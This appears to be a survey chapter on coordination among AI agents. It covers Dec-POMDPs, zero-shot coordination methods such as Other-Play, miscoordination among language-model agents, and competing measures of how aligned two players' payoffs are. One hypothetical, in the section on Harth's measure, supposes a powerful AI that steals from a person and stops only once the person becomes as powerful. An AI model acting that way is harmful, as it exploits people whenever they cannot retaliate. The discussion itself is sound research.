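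Two delivery robots that meet in a corridor could pass safely because each has a program that steers it to the right, even if neither has any model of the other. Lewis would deny that the robots themselves have a convention, because they expect nothing of each other. Gilbert would also deny it, because she holds that the parties to a convention jointly accept a principle and hold one another responsible for keeping to it. This is close to the joint intention that some theories of teamwork require. The philosopher Ruth Millikan sets a much weaker requirement. She defines a convention as a pattern that a population reproduces mainly because of precedent, and she doesn't think reasoning is needed to sustain it. The robots' rule would be a convention in her sense if engineers gave it to them simply because earlier robots had kept right.

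In *Coordination, team reasoning, and solution thinking* (2018), the philosopher of economics Francesco Guala argues that people look for the solution to their shared problem and only then form beliefs about what the others will do. On this view, common beliefs are a result of coordination, not a condition for it. In *Solving the Hi-lo Paradox*, Guala describes successful coordination as "belief-less" and explains it by simple reasoning from ends to means, with very little guessing about what others think.

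The difference matters when the corridor robots meet one that keeps left. Robots that merely match will keep colliding with it. Robots that form expectations can notice that the newcomer keeps left and move over. Robots that hold one another to a joint commitment might also tell the newcomer about the rule, or wait for it to pass.

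## Training agents on one shared reward

A developer who builds every agent in a system can give them all the same goal. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error at once, the usual way to do this is to pay all of them one common reward. Hammond and colleagues list reasons why one principal might want several agents in the first place. Parts of the job may have to happen in different places at the same time, a single agent in charge of everything might face an intractable problem, and a group can carry on when one member fails. (Agents that each learn from a reward of their own are a different matter, closer to repeated games.)

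Agents that share one reward are perfectly aligned with each other by construction. The developer still has to find behaviours that work well together, and may also want the agents to work with partners that someone else trained.

### The standard model

Researchers usually describe such tasks as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Suppose two robots have to push a heavy box to a door. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) writes the model as a tuple with seven parts, ⟨I, S, A, T, R, Ω, O⟩:

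- I is the set of agents, here the two robots.
- S is the set of states. One state is one complete arrangement of the robots, the box and the door.
- A contains a set of actions for each agent, such as moving, pushing or waiting. One action from each agent makes up a joint action a.
- T gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) that joint action a in state s leads to state s′. The box might move only if both robots push.
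- R gives the reward R(s, a), a single number that all the agents receive. It might be 10 when the box reaches the door and −1 for every step before that.
- Ω contains a set of possible observations for each agent, such as what its own camera can show.
- O gives the probability O(o | a, s′) that the agents receive the observations o after joint action a has led to state s′.

A task also needs a starting state and, if it ends after a fixed number of steps, a horizon T (a different T from the transition function). Each agent i follows a local policy πᵢ, which tells it what to do after any history of its own actions and observations. The local policies together form a joint policy π, and the aim is to maximise the expected total reward:

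J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)].

This is a common-payoff game played over time, with the added difficulty that each robot must act only on its own observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved how much difficulty this adds when the horizon is shorter than the number of states.

| Problem | Who decides | Complexity |
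|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process (MDP) | One agent that sees the state | P-complete, so polynomial time is enough |
| Partially observable MDP | One agent with incomplete observations | PSPACE-complete, and exact algorithms take exponential time at worst |
| Dec-POMDP | Two or more agents, each with its own observations | NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time |

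(NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and a complete problem is as hard as any in its class.)

The double exponential arises because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of observation histories, which itself grows exponentially with the number of decisions. For example, an agent might choose between two actions five times and get one of two observations after each choice but the last. It can then face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 observation histories. A plan picks an action for each history, so the agent has 2³¹ possible plans, about two billion. Two such agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint plans, and a sixth decision more than squares that number.

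The proof by Bernstein and colleagues also illustrates the difficulty the agents face, by turning a tiling puzzle into a Dec-POMDP. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of certain types can cover a large grid so that all neighbours fit. In the game, each agent sees one randomly chosen position on the grid and names a tile for it, without knowing which position the other agent has seen. They lose a point if the positions are the same and the tiles differ, or if the positions are adjacent and the tiles don't fit. To be sure of never losing a point, both agents must choose their tiles from the same valid tiling of the whole grid.

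Missing information is only part of the difficulty. With three or more agents, the problem remains NEXP-complete even if their combined observations always reveal the exact state. If the agents could share all their observations instantly and without penalty, a planner could treat them as a single agent that controls all their actions.

### How learners miss the best outcome

Agents can fail to find the best outcome even in a one-move game with no hidden state. Claus and Boutilier, in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced what became known as the climbing game. Both players receive the number in the cell:

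| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is plainly (A, A). Now suppose each player is an independent learner, which ignores the other player and keeps a running average of what each of its own actions has earned. Early in training, both choose more or less at random. The row player's averages are then

- A: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 ≈ −6.3
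- B: (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 ≈ −5.7
- C: (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 ≈ 1.7.

The column player's averages are about −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both learners therefore drift towards C, which gives them 5. If they keep exploring, the row player can discover that B against C yields 6, and the column player can then discover that B against B yields 7. They stop there because (B, B) is an equilibrium, and a player who switches to A alone gets −30. If the row player expects its partner to choose either A or B, A is its best choice only when the partner is more than 73% likely to choose A.

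*Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) calls this failure relative overgeneralization. Agents come to prefer a worse equilibrium because their own action in it does better against arbitrary actions by the partner. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the value of A as "shadowed", because A looks bad to a learner unless the partner already chooses it often enough.

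Tracking the partner's actions doesn't necessarily solve this. Claus and Boutilier distinguish independent learners from learners that estimate the value of each joint action and also track what their partner tends to do. The second kind would record the 11 separately from A's other payoffs, but if it weights those payoffs by how often a random partner has chosen each column, it still values A at −6.3.

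The climbing game is harder for the learners than for their developer, who can read the table and have both agents choose A. Real tasks rarely have such a table. Hammond and colleagues add that when several agents learn in a complex environment, it can be unclear whose action produced a good or bad result, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

### Self-play and cross-play

A common way to train a team is self-play, in which one learning program controls all the players and improves them together. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. Those are two-player zero-sum games, so it doesn't matter which optimal strategy the program learns.

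In a common-payoff game, it matters a great deal whether agents were trained together. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that avoid a collision if both swerve left or both swerve right. Each training run settles on one side at random, so robots from the same run never crash, but robots from two different runs crash half the time. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) calls such arbitrary conventions "handshakes".

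Researchers measure the problem by comparing two scores. Suppose separate training runs produce the joint policies π and ρ. The self-play score J(π₁, π₂) measures how well agents that trained together perform, and the cross-play score J(π₁, ρ₂) measures the same for agents that did not. If the self-play score is much higher, the agents have learned to work with one particular partner.

Agents can do far worse with new partners than with the ones they trained with. In the card game Hanabi, players see one another's cards but not their own, and they use a limited supply of hints to help one another play cards in the right order. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the best reinforcement learning method for the game. The agents averaged 23.97 out of a possible 25 with the partners they had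 trained with and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

### The lever that nobody would choose in training

Hu and colleagues called the task of doing well with such strangers zero-shot coordination. They asked which learning rule several AI designers should agree on if their agents will have to work together in Dec-POMDPs that nobody knows in advance. A learning rule is a general method for turning a task into a policy. The designers can't compare the policies the rule produces, and their agents then meet once, with no further training.

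In their simplest example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers. Each gets 1 if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers are unmarked, so none can serve as a focal point. Each player can only choose at random, so the expected payoff is 1/10.

Now suppose one lever pays 0.9 and the other nine still pay 1. The players have no shared way to tell those nine apart, so if each picks one of them at random, the expected payoff is 1/9, or about 0.11. Only one lever pays 0.9, so both players can identify it and get 0.9 every time. Self-play never leads to that choice, because a pair that trains together can settle on a particular lever that pays 1.

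Other-Play, the learning rule that Hu and colleagues propose, builds this reasoning into training. It uses a set Φ of symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the task that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any shuffle of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))], with φ drawn at random from Φ,

which pairs the agent with a partner that follows the same policy under a random relabelling. A policy of always pulling a particular 1-point lever now matches its relabelled copy only one time in nine. More generally, suppose a policy chooses the 0.9 lever with probability q and one of the others with probability 1 − q. Its expected payoff is

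0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9,

which is 1/9 at q = 0, 0.9 at q = 1, and never higher than 0.9 in between. Training therefore leads to the 0.9 lever.

The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them during training. They also tested an extra training task in which an agent predicts whether each of its own cards is playable.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
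| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores hardly differ, so a developer who looked only at them would have had no way of telling these agents apart.

Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play with their best Other-Play agent and with an earlier self-play agent. The pairs averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so this kind of cross-play score is evidently a poor guide to how well an agent plays with people.

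### What may separate designers share?

Other-Play requires the symmetries as input, and Cui and colleagues point out that finding them is computationally hard. They instead used k-level reasoning, in which each level of player learns to respond to the level below. Hu and colleagues had tried this in Hanabi without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the levels at the same time.

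Treutlein and colleagues found a deeper problem, which they show with a game of two levers and two rounds. The players get 1 in each round if they choose the same lever and −1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other chose. Without labels, they can only choose at random in the first round. If they happen to match, they have something to build on. Both can repeat their choice, or both can switch to the other lever. Either plan gives an expected total of

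0 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½,

because the first round is worth 0 on average, a match then guarantees 1, and after a mismatch they are guessing again. Other-Play rates the two plans equally, and in the experiments separate training runs learned both. When a repeater meets a switcher, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the expected total falls to −½.

A tie-breaking rule fixes this. Treutlein and colleagues used a neural network with fixed random weights to score each candidate policy, and chose the policy with the highest score. They proved that Other-Play with suitable tie-breaking is optimal for the problem as they formalised it, where designers share an algorithm but no labels.

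Treutlein and colleagues then argued that their own solution relies on an arbitrary convention, the random network, which zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. Designers who can agree on a random network in advance might in many cases just as well agree on a lever. They suggest letting designers share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds, and they admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. "Repeat what worked" seems to count as an idea that designers could share.

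### Joining a team that did not expect you

Ad hoc teamwork assumes less about the partners than zero-shot coordination does. An agent joins teammates that may not have been prepared to work with strangers, like a robot joining an existing robot football team. It typically learns about them as they play and tries to respond as well as possible to whatever they do. In zero-shot coordination, designers prepare both agents to work with strangers and fix their policies before they meet.

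The lever game shows how much this changes the right answer. Suppose the partner comes from an unknown self-play run, which could have settled on any of the nine levers that pay 1:

| The agent's choice | Partner trained by self-play | Partner trained by Other-Play |
|---|---|---|
| One of the nine levers, at random | 1/9 | 0 |
| The 0.9 lever | 0 | 0.9 |

The 0.9 lever is the best choice with one partner and worthless with the other, although all three agents have the same payoffs.

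### Training in many kitchens

For some years after these results, a popular approach was to train an agent with a varied population of partners on one task. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead trained agents by self-play, with no population of partners, on a task whose layout kept changing.

The first experiment used a small grid on which two agents must move to different green squares. Plain self-play fails with new partners here because one run learns "red goes up, blue goes down" and another learns the opposite. Agents with varied training scored 0.931 with new partners on a layout they had never seen, where perfect play would score 0.955. On 100 newly generated layouts, they scored 0.966. When agents could see only the squares around them, those with varied training scored 0.74, compared with 0.61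 for those trained with a population of partners and 0.03 for plain self-play. A version with two pairs of destinations was much harder. On its fixed layout, agents with varied training scored only 0.404, still above the population method's 0.251.

The larger test used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver food together. Earlier work had used at most five kitchens. Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and they kept the original five out of training. Their agents still did better in cross-play on those five than competing agents that had trained on them. On 100 new kitchens, agents trained with the two main competing methods, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, scored zero, apparently because they had learned sequences of moves for one kitchen rather than a general way to play.

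The results with 80 human partners were more mixed. The agents with varied training scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, which had practised in the test kitchens. People still rated the agents with varied training as better partners than E3T, and those agents bumped into people least. Jha and colleagues suggest that keeping out of the way is a norm that helps in any kitchen and with any partner.

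The "new environments" are new layouts with the same rules and reward. The agents also needed memory to learn the small grid task at all, which suggests that they adapt by watching their partner. Varied training would probably help less in the lever game, where each player moves once and cannot watch the other first. More variety does not always help. When Jha and colleagues combined varied kitchens with E3T's randomised partners, the score on the original five kitchens fell from 130.51 to 28.21, perhaps because the combination needed larger networks and longer training.

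### Language models meeting a stranger

Language models have much in common because they learn from much of the same human writing. But they can also learn incompatible conventions, as the American-trained and Indian-trained driving models did. In that experiment, which Hammond and colleagues describe in an appendix, the models were trained on questions and answers about each country's rules. A separate model, GPT-4 Vision, described simulated scenes in which an emergency vehicle came from behind on a two-lane road. Each driving model then chose a simple action, such as "move to right lane". A run counted as a failure if conflicting moves blocked the emergency vehicle.

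Pairing two American-trained models would have tested more directly whether the clash of conventions caused the failures. Hammond and colleagues caution that the experiment leaves out complex sensors and continuous control. It shows how such a failure could arise but gives little evidence of how often it would happen on real roads.

The researchers in that experiment built in the conflicting conventions, but *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* reports that models also develop them on their own. In its main game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Both players gain 10 for a right guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or off without penalty, or give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also drop out for a small reward.

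If Bob reads the light correctly with probability q, using it earns 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 on average, which beats the sure 5 from removing the wall only when q is above 3/4. Nothing in the game determines whether "on" means cat or dog. Yet in one episode Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, treated "on" as the natural signal for a cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, thought it naturally meant a dog.

More capable models did not reliably do better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched the light on regardless of the animal. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2. These results are some evidence against the hope that miscoordination will fade as models improve. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy reduced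 how often it removed the wall from about 75% of cases to about 5%. In the remaining cases it always switched the light on, which gave its copy no information.

Language models can use words to coordinate, which the unlabelled levers did not allow, but words also give them more ways to disagree. In another game, one lever gave a slightly higher reward than the rest and a different lever carried a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the highest reward. Some models relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat) in German.

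The proposed remedy is a short text that all developers add to their agents' prompts. One version tells agents to avoid any signalling convention that they could swap for an equivalent one, which is roughly Other-Play in plain English. Agents given this version consistently removed the wall, and GPT-5.2 failed less often in five of the nine games tested. Developers would still have to agree on the text, so the question of what they may share remains. The text can also make agents too cautious. In games where they had time to work out a convention together, they kept choosing the safe option instead.

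## Measuring how far agents' preferences agree

Agents that share one reward agree completely, and the two players of Matching Pennies disagree completely. Most pairs of agents fall somewhere in between. In 2021 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, asked what number expresses how aligned two players are, given any payoff table for them, and whether calculating it takes more information than the table contains.

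Turner thought that common-payoff games should score highest and that constant-sum games, where the payoffs have the same total in every outcome (zero in Matching Pennies), should score lowest. Adding 3 to all of one player's payoffs, or halving them, should not change the score, because that player's preferences stay the same. Turner also thought that the score might differ between the two players. If one player of the Prisoner's Dilemma always cooperates and the other always defects, it seems reasonable to call the cooperator aligned with the defector but not the reverse.

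These requirements can conflict even at the ends of the scale. If every outcome gives both players a payoff of 1, the game is both common-payoff and constant-sum.

### Correlating the payoffs

The simplest proposal is to treat each outcome as a data point and calculate the correlation between the two players' payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's payoffs average 1.5. Measured from that average, the four outcomes are (0.5, 0.5), (−1.5, 1.5), (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). The correlation is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the squares, which is the same for both players:

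(0.25 − 2.25 − 2.25 + 0.25) / (0.25 + 2.25 + 2.25 + 0.25) = −4/5 = −0.8.

The same calculation gives 1 for Hi-Lo, about 0.64 for Battle of the Sexes and −1 for Matching Pennies. The values for Hi-Lo and Matching Pennies are the ones Turner wanted, and rescaling a player's payoffs doesn't change the results.

Long before Turner asked the question, the economist Zizzo (2000) proposed in *Game Harmony* that the correlation between players' payoffs could measure how far their interests conflict. He also explained why the measure should cover every outcome, not only the equilibria. In the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get the same payoff, so a measure based only on equilibria would show no conflict.

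Some of the scores are odd, though. In Aumann's version of the Stag Hunt, both hunters like the same outcome best, yet their payoffs have a correlation of −0.28, because in two of the outcomes one hunter gets 8 and the other gets nothing. Battle of the Sexes scores far higher, although its players disagree about which outcome is best.

Turner objected that correlation always gives both players the same score, doesn't account for how they make decisions, and gives every outcome equal weight. To see the problem with equal weighting, suppose each player in Hi-Lo gets a third move, which hands 10 units of their own payoff to the other player. Neither would use it, since A and B are both better whatever the other player does. But the correlation falls from 1 to about −0.98, because in four of the nine outcomes one player loses 10 and the other gains 10.

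One remedy is to delete such moves first. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) models debaters whose interests partly conflict. It removes dominated strategies, those that another strategy beats whatever the opponent does, and then correlates the ranks of the debaters' payoffs. This restores Hi-Lo's score of 1. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is itself a dominated strategy. Deleting it leaves only mutual defection, and a correlation can't be computed from a single outcome. The index is likewise undefined in the debate model wherever only one strategy remains.

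Correlation between players' payoffs predicts fairly well what people do. Zizzo (2004), in *Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games*, reports experiments in which simple measures of this kind correlated with how often people cooperated, at above 0.8 for well-known games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt and above 0.55 for randomly generated ones. *Perceived harmony, similarity and cooperation in 2 x 2 games*, by Zizzo and Tan, explains around half of the variation in average cooperation rates with simple regressions. Ignoring how players reason may therefore matter less than Turner feared, at least when the players are people. But these studies correlated sums of money, so they measured how far the players' incentives agreed. Money doesn't capture all the preferences of people who care about each other or about fairness.

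### Judging a player by what it does for the other

Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on AI alignment, answered Turner with a measure of what one player actually does for the other. Hold the row player's strategy fixed, and find the worst and the best payoffs that the column player could give the row player in response. The column player's alignment with the row player is

(what the row player gets − the worst) / (the best − the worst),

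which is 0 if the column player did as much harm as possible and 1 if it did as much good as possible. In Hi-Lo, the results are:

| Row's move | Column's move | Row gets | Worst and best that Column could do | Column's alignment with Row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2 | 0 and 2 | 1 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 and 2 | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| B | B | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |

The players' payoffs are always identical, but the measure can take either of its extreme values. It is 1 at the poor equilibrium, (B, B), because choosing B is the most a player can do for a partner who has also chosen B. It is 0 when the players choose different actions. By this measure, two travel assistants that want the same trip but book different weeks would be completely misaligned.

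In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator scores 1 and a defector scores 0, whatever the other player does. This is the one-sided result that Turner was looking for. In Battle of the Sexes, the score is 1 if the players meet, 0 if they don't, and 1/3 when both randomise as in the mixed equilibrium. The score also varies in Matching Pennies, where the column player scores 1 for deliberately losing and 0 for winning.

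Sometimes the formula gives no answer. In the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, the row player tosses a fair coin, so the column player's choice doesn't affect the row player's expected payoff. The row player's best and worst expected payoffs are then equal, and the formula divides zero by zero. The same happens in the mixed equilibrium of Hi-Lo. Kosoy's remedy is to let the column player choose after seeing the row player's move. If the column player then does what is best for itself, the score is 1 in Hi-Lo and Battle of the Sexes and 0 in the other two games. But the remedy gets Hi-Lo right by removing the coordination problem that made it difficult, since the column player has already seen its partner's move.

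Turner was satisfied with Kosoy's answer, and thought it a strength that the formula doesn't use the column player's own payoffs. Another participant in the discussion objected that it answers a different question, because "aligned" and "misaligned" describe agents and incentives, while an outcome is only good or bad for a player. Calling an AI system aligned with someone means expecting it to act in ways that suit them across many situations, and a score for one choice in one game can't support that expectation. If the "game" were defined to include everything the system ever does, a high score would mean that its behaviour as a whole serves the person well. That is desirable, but the formula isn't needed to say so.

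The objection seems right, since an agent can serve another well or badly by accident.

### Comparing two rankings of the same moves

Rafael Harth answered Turner with a measure that uses only the players' preferences. It assumes that the row player moves second and chooses its best response. The column player can then rank its moves by how well they turn out for itself, and again by how well they turn out for the row player. The column player's alignment with the row player is the similarity of the two rankings, from −1 if they are opposite to 1 if they are the same.

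The two players can have different alignment scores. Suppose Alice and Bob each name a number, a and b, and Alice gets a + b while Bob gets b − a. Raising b helps both of them, so Bob is perfectly aligned with Alice. Raising a helps Alice but hurts Bob, so Alice is completely misaligned with Bob.

Hi-Lo scores 1, because both players would like the column player to choose A. The Prisoner's Dilemma scores −1. The row player will defect in any case, so if the column player cooperated instead of defecting, the column player would get 0 instead of 1 and the row player would get 3 instead of 1. Battle of the Sexes also scores −1, which is more surprising. The row player will follow the column player to either place, so they are certain to meet and disagree only about where. In Matching Pennies, the row player wins whichever side the column player shows. Both players therefore rank the column player's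 two options equally, and the score depends on the rule for handling ties.

Harth considered ranking the moves by how the player actually makes decisions, but rejected the idea because of the following case. A powerful AI can steal a person's belongings, in which case the AI gains 2 and the person loses 10. If the person tries to steal from the AI, it retaliates and the person loses 100. The AI therefore steals and the person does nothing. Now suppose the person becomes as powerful as the AI, so that by stealing from it the person gains 2 and the AI loses 10. The game is now a Prisoner's Dilemma. According to some theories of rational choice, two agents that reason alike should cooperate in this game, because each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion. If both follow such a theory, the AI stops stealing.

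Only the person's power has changed, and the AI wants exactly what it wanted before, yet a measure based on the AI's decisions would show it becoming aligned with the person. Harth concludes that cooperating for game-theoretic reasons is not what people mean by alignment. The argument is persuasive, and it applies equally to an agent that cooperates because it expects to meet its partner again, so tests for a shared goal have to vary the incentives.

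### Separating misalignment from poor coordination

Jacob Stavrianos, whose research project Turner supervised, compared three quantities: the welfare the players achieve, the highest welfare they could achieve together, and the total they would get if each could have its own favourite outcome at the same time. Writing a for the outcome they reach,

Σ uᵢ(a) ≤ max Σ uᵢ ≤ Σ max uᵢ.

The left-hand inequality holds because no outcome has more welfare than the best one. The right-hand inequality holds because, in the outcome with the highest welfare, each player's payoff is at most its payoff in its own favourite outcome, and the same is true of the sums over all players. Stavrianos called these the Coordination-Alignment inequalities. The gap between achieved welfare and the highest achievable welfare is the loss from poor coordination, and the gap between the highest achievable welfare and the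 sum of the players' own best payoffs is the loss from misalignment.

| Game and outcome | Achieved | Best achievable | Sum of own bests | Coordination loss | Misalignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Lo, both choose B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Hi-Lo, they miss each other | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Battle of the Sexes, they miss each other | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, both defect | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
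| Matching Pennies, any outcome | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The alignment score is the negative of the misalignment loss. It is 0 for Hi-Lo, −1 for Battle of the Sexes, and −2 for the other two games. Unlike Kosoy's measure, it does not change when the players in Hi-Lo choose different options, because the whole loss is counted as coordination loss. In Matching Pennies, the players have nothing to coordinate on, so the whole loss comes from misalignment.

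The label "coordination loss" is misleading in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who both defect lose 2 in that column, but they matched their actions and neither misjudged the other. They defected because each does better by defecting. The first gap therefore measures how much welfare the players missed, but it doesn't distinguish a failure to coordinate from a failure to cooperate.

A score of 0 requires only that some outcome be every player's favourite, not that the players' payoffs be identical. The Stag Hunt therefore scores 0 even though its payoffs are negatively correlated. If both hunters settle for hares, they lose 4, all of which counts as a coordination loss.

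The score depends on the scale of the payoffs. Adding a constant to one player's payoffs raises both terms equally, so the score stays the same, but multiplying every payoff in Battle of the Sexes by 3 changes its score from −1 to −3. The game then looks more misaligned than the Prisoner's Dilemma, although the players' preferences haven't changed. Stavrianos acknowledged that unlikely outcomes can also distort the score. When Hi-Lo includes the extra move that hands over 10, each player's favourite outcome is to receive the 10, and the score drops from 0 to −16.

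Another answer to Turner's question reduces the problem of scale by dividing:

(achieved welfare − lowest possible welfare) / (sum of own bests − lowest possible welfare).

At the best outcome of each game, this gives 1 for Hi-Lo, 0.75 for Battle of the Sexes, 0.5 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0 for Matching Pennies. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number no longer changes the score, but multiplying only one player's payoffs still can. For example, if the column player's payoffs in Battle of the Sexes are ten times as large, the best score rises from 0.75 to about 0.95. And because the formula uses the welfare the players achieve, Hi-Lo players who both choose B score only 0.5, so the score again depends on coordination as well as preferences.

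### How much the players would have to care

Another approach measures how much the payoffs would have to change for the players to choose a good outcome. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) adds α times the total welfare to each player's payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest welfare becomes an equilibrium in which no player randomizes.

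In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 2 + 4α, and defecting is worth 3 + 3α. Cooperating is at least as good once α reaches 1, so the selfishness level is 1. Hi-Lo and Battle of the Sexes have a level of 0 because their best outcomes are already equilibria. Matching Pennies has an infinite level because its welfare is always zero, so adding any multiple of welfare to the payoffs changes nothing. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number doesn't affect the level.

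Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, let players sign a contract under which each keeps a share s of their own reward and gives the rest to the other. They look for the largest s at which cooperating is the best choice whatever the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player facing a cooperator gets 2 by cooperating and 3s by defecting. A player facing a defector gets 3(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting. In both cases, cooperating gives the higher reward when s is below 2/3.

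The two results agree. Someone who keeps 2/3 and receives 1/3 of the other's reward weighs their own reward twice as heavily as the other's, and so does a player with α = 1. Correlation changes sign at the same point. If each player adds half of the other's payoff to their own, the table becomes

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

and the correlation is exactly 0. Each player's payoff now depends only on what the other does, so cooperating has stopped being a sacrifice.

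With more than two players, it also matters whose interests are linked, which an average over all pairs would not show. Willis and colleagues compare two games in which each of three players gains 1 by defecting and can instead create a benefit of 3 for others. If the benefit is split between the other two, the players can keep at most 3/5 of their rewards. If the benefit goes only to the next player in a circle, players who share equally with everyone can still keep at most 3/5, but they can keep 3/4 if each gives a share only to the player whose help it needs.

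Payoff tables are rarely available for realistic environments, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the share by training agents. They took agents that had learned to act selfishly in games about harvesting apples or mushrooms and gradually made them share more of their rewards. In one game, the group's average total was 208 when agents kept 46% of their own rewards, 295 at 33% and 540 at 29%. Sharing still more brought no clear improvement. Such an estimate depends on the learning algorithm as well as the game, because agents may fail to find a good joint policy even when their incentives favour it.

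A sharing contract gives each agent part of what the others earn, so each has a reason to help the others even if it remains as selfish as before. The contract aligns the agents' incentives for as long as it lasts.

### The game, the players or what they do

The measures disagree most about the games in the middle:

| Measure | Hi-Lo | Battle of the Sexes | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma | Matching Pennies |
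|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff correlation | 1 | 0.64 | −0.28 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Kosoy, if Column sees Row's move and responds selfishly | 1 | 1 | 1 after stag, 0 after hare | 0 | 0 |
| Harth | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | Depends on ties |
| Coordination-Alignment score | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Selfishness level (higher is worse) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Infinite |

Battle of the Sexes can count as perfectly aligned, mostly aligned or completely opposed, depending on the measure. The players both want to meet but disagree about where, and each measure weights these two facts differently. The correct weighting can't be calculated without first deciding what the measure will be used for.

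*Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) describes another mathematical way to divide a game into aligned and opposed parts. Every game splits into a potential game, where interests are said to be aligned, and a harmonic game, where they are said to be opposed. In a potential game, a single function tracks what any player gains by changing its own move. The Prisoner's Dilemma has such a function, the number of defectors, because each player always gains 1 by defecting. It therefore belongs with the aligned games, and of the four original tables only Matching Pennies is harmonic. The split is useful for predicting where learning will lead, but it doesn't match what most people mean by aligned interests, because it depends only on how a player's move affects that player and not on how it affects the other.

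*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) measures misalignment using the agents' goals instead of payoff tables. It defines a population's misalignment on a given matter as the probability that two agents drawn at random hold incompatible goals. If ten agents split evenly between two incompatible goals, that probability is 5/9. Each matter is measured separately, so two travel assistants could be fully aligned about dates but fully misaligned about hotels. The combined measure weights each matter by how much the agents care about it, so the disagreement about hotels doesn't count if one assistant doesn't care about hotels at all. Someone still has to judge which goals are incompatible, which a payoff table would have shown.

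These differences stem from a disagreement about what payoffs are. Turner allowed that a player of a zero-sum game might choose to lose, and so be aligned with its opponent. Critics replied that if payoffs express what a player wants, a player who reliably does the opposite, rather than making occasional mistakes, must want something else, and the payoffs have been written down wrong. If payoffs are points or money, two people can play the same game with very different attitudes to each other, and no measure calculated from the payoff table will detect the difference.

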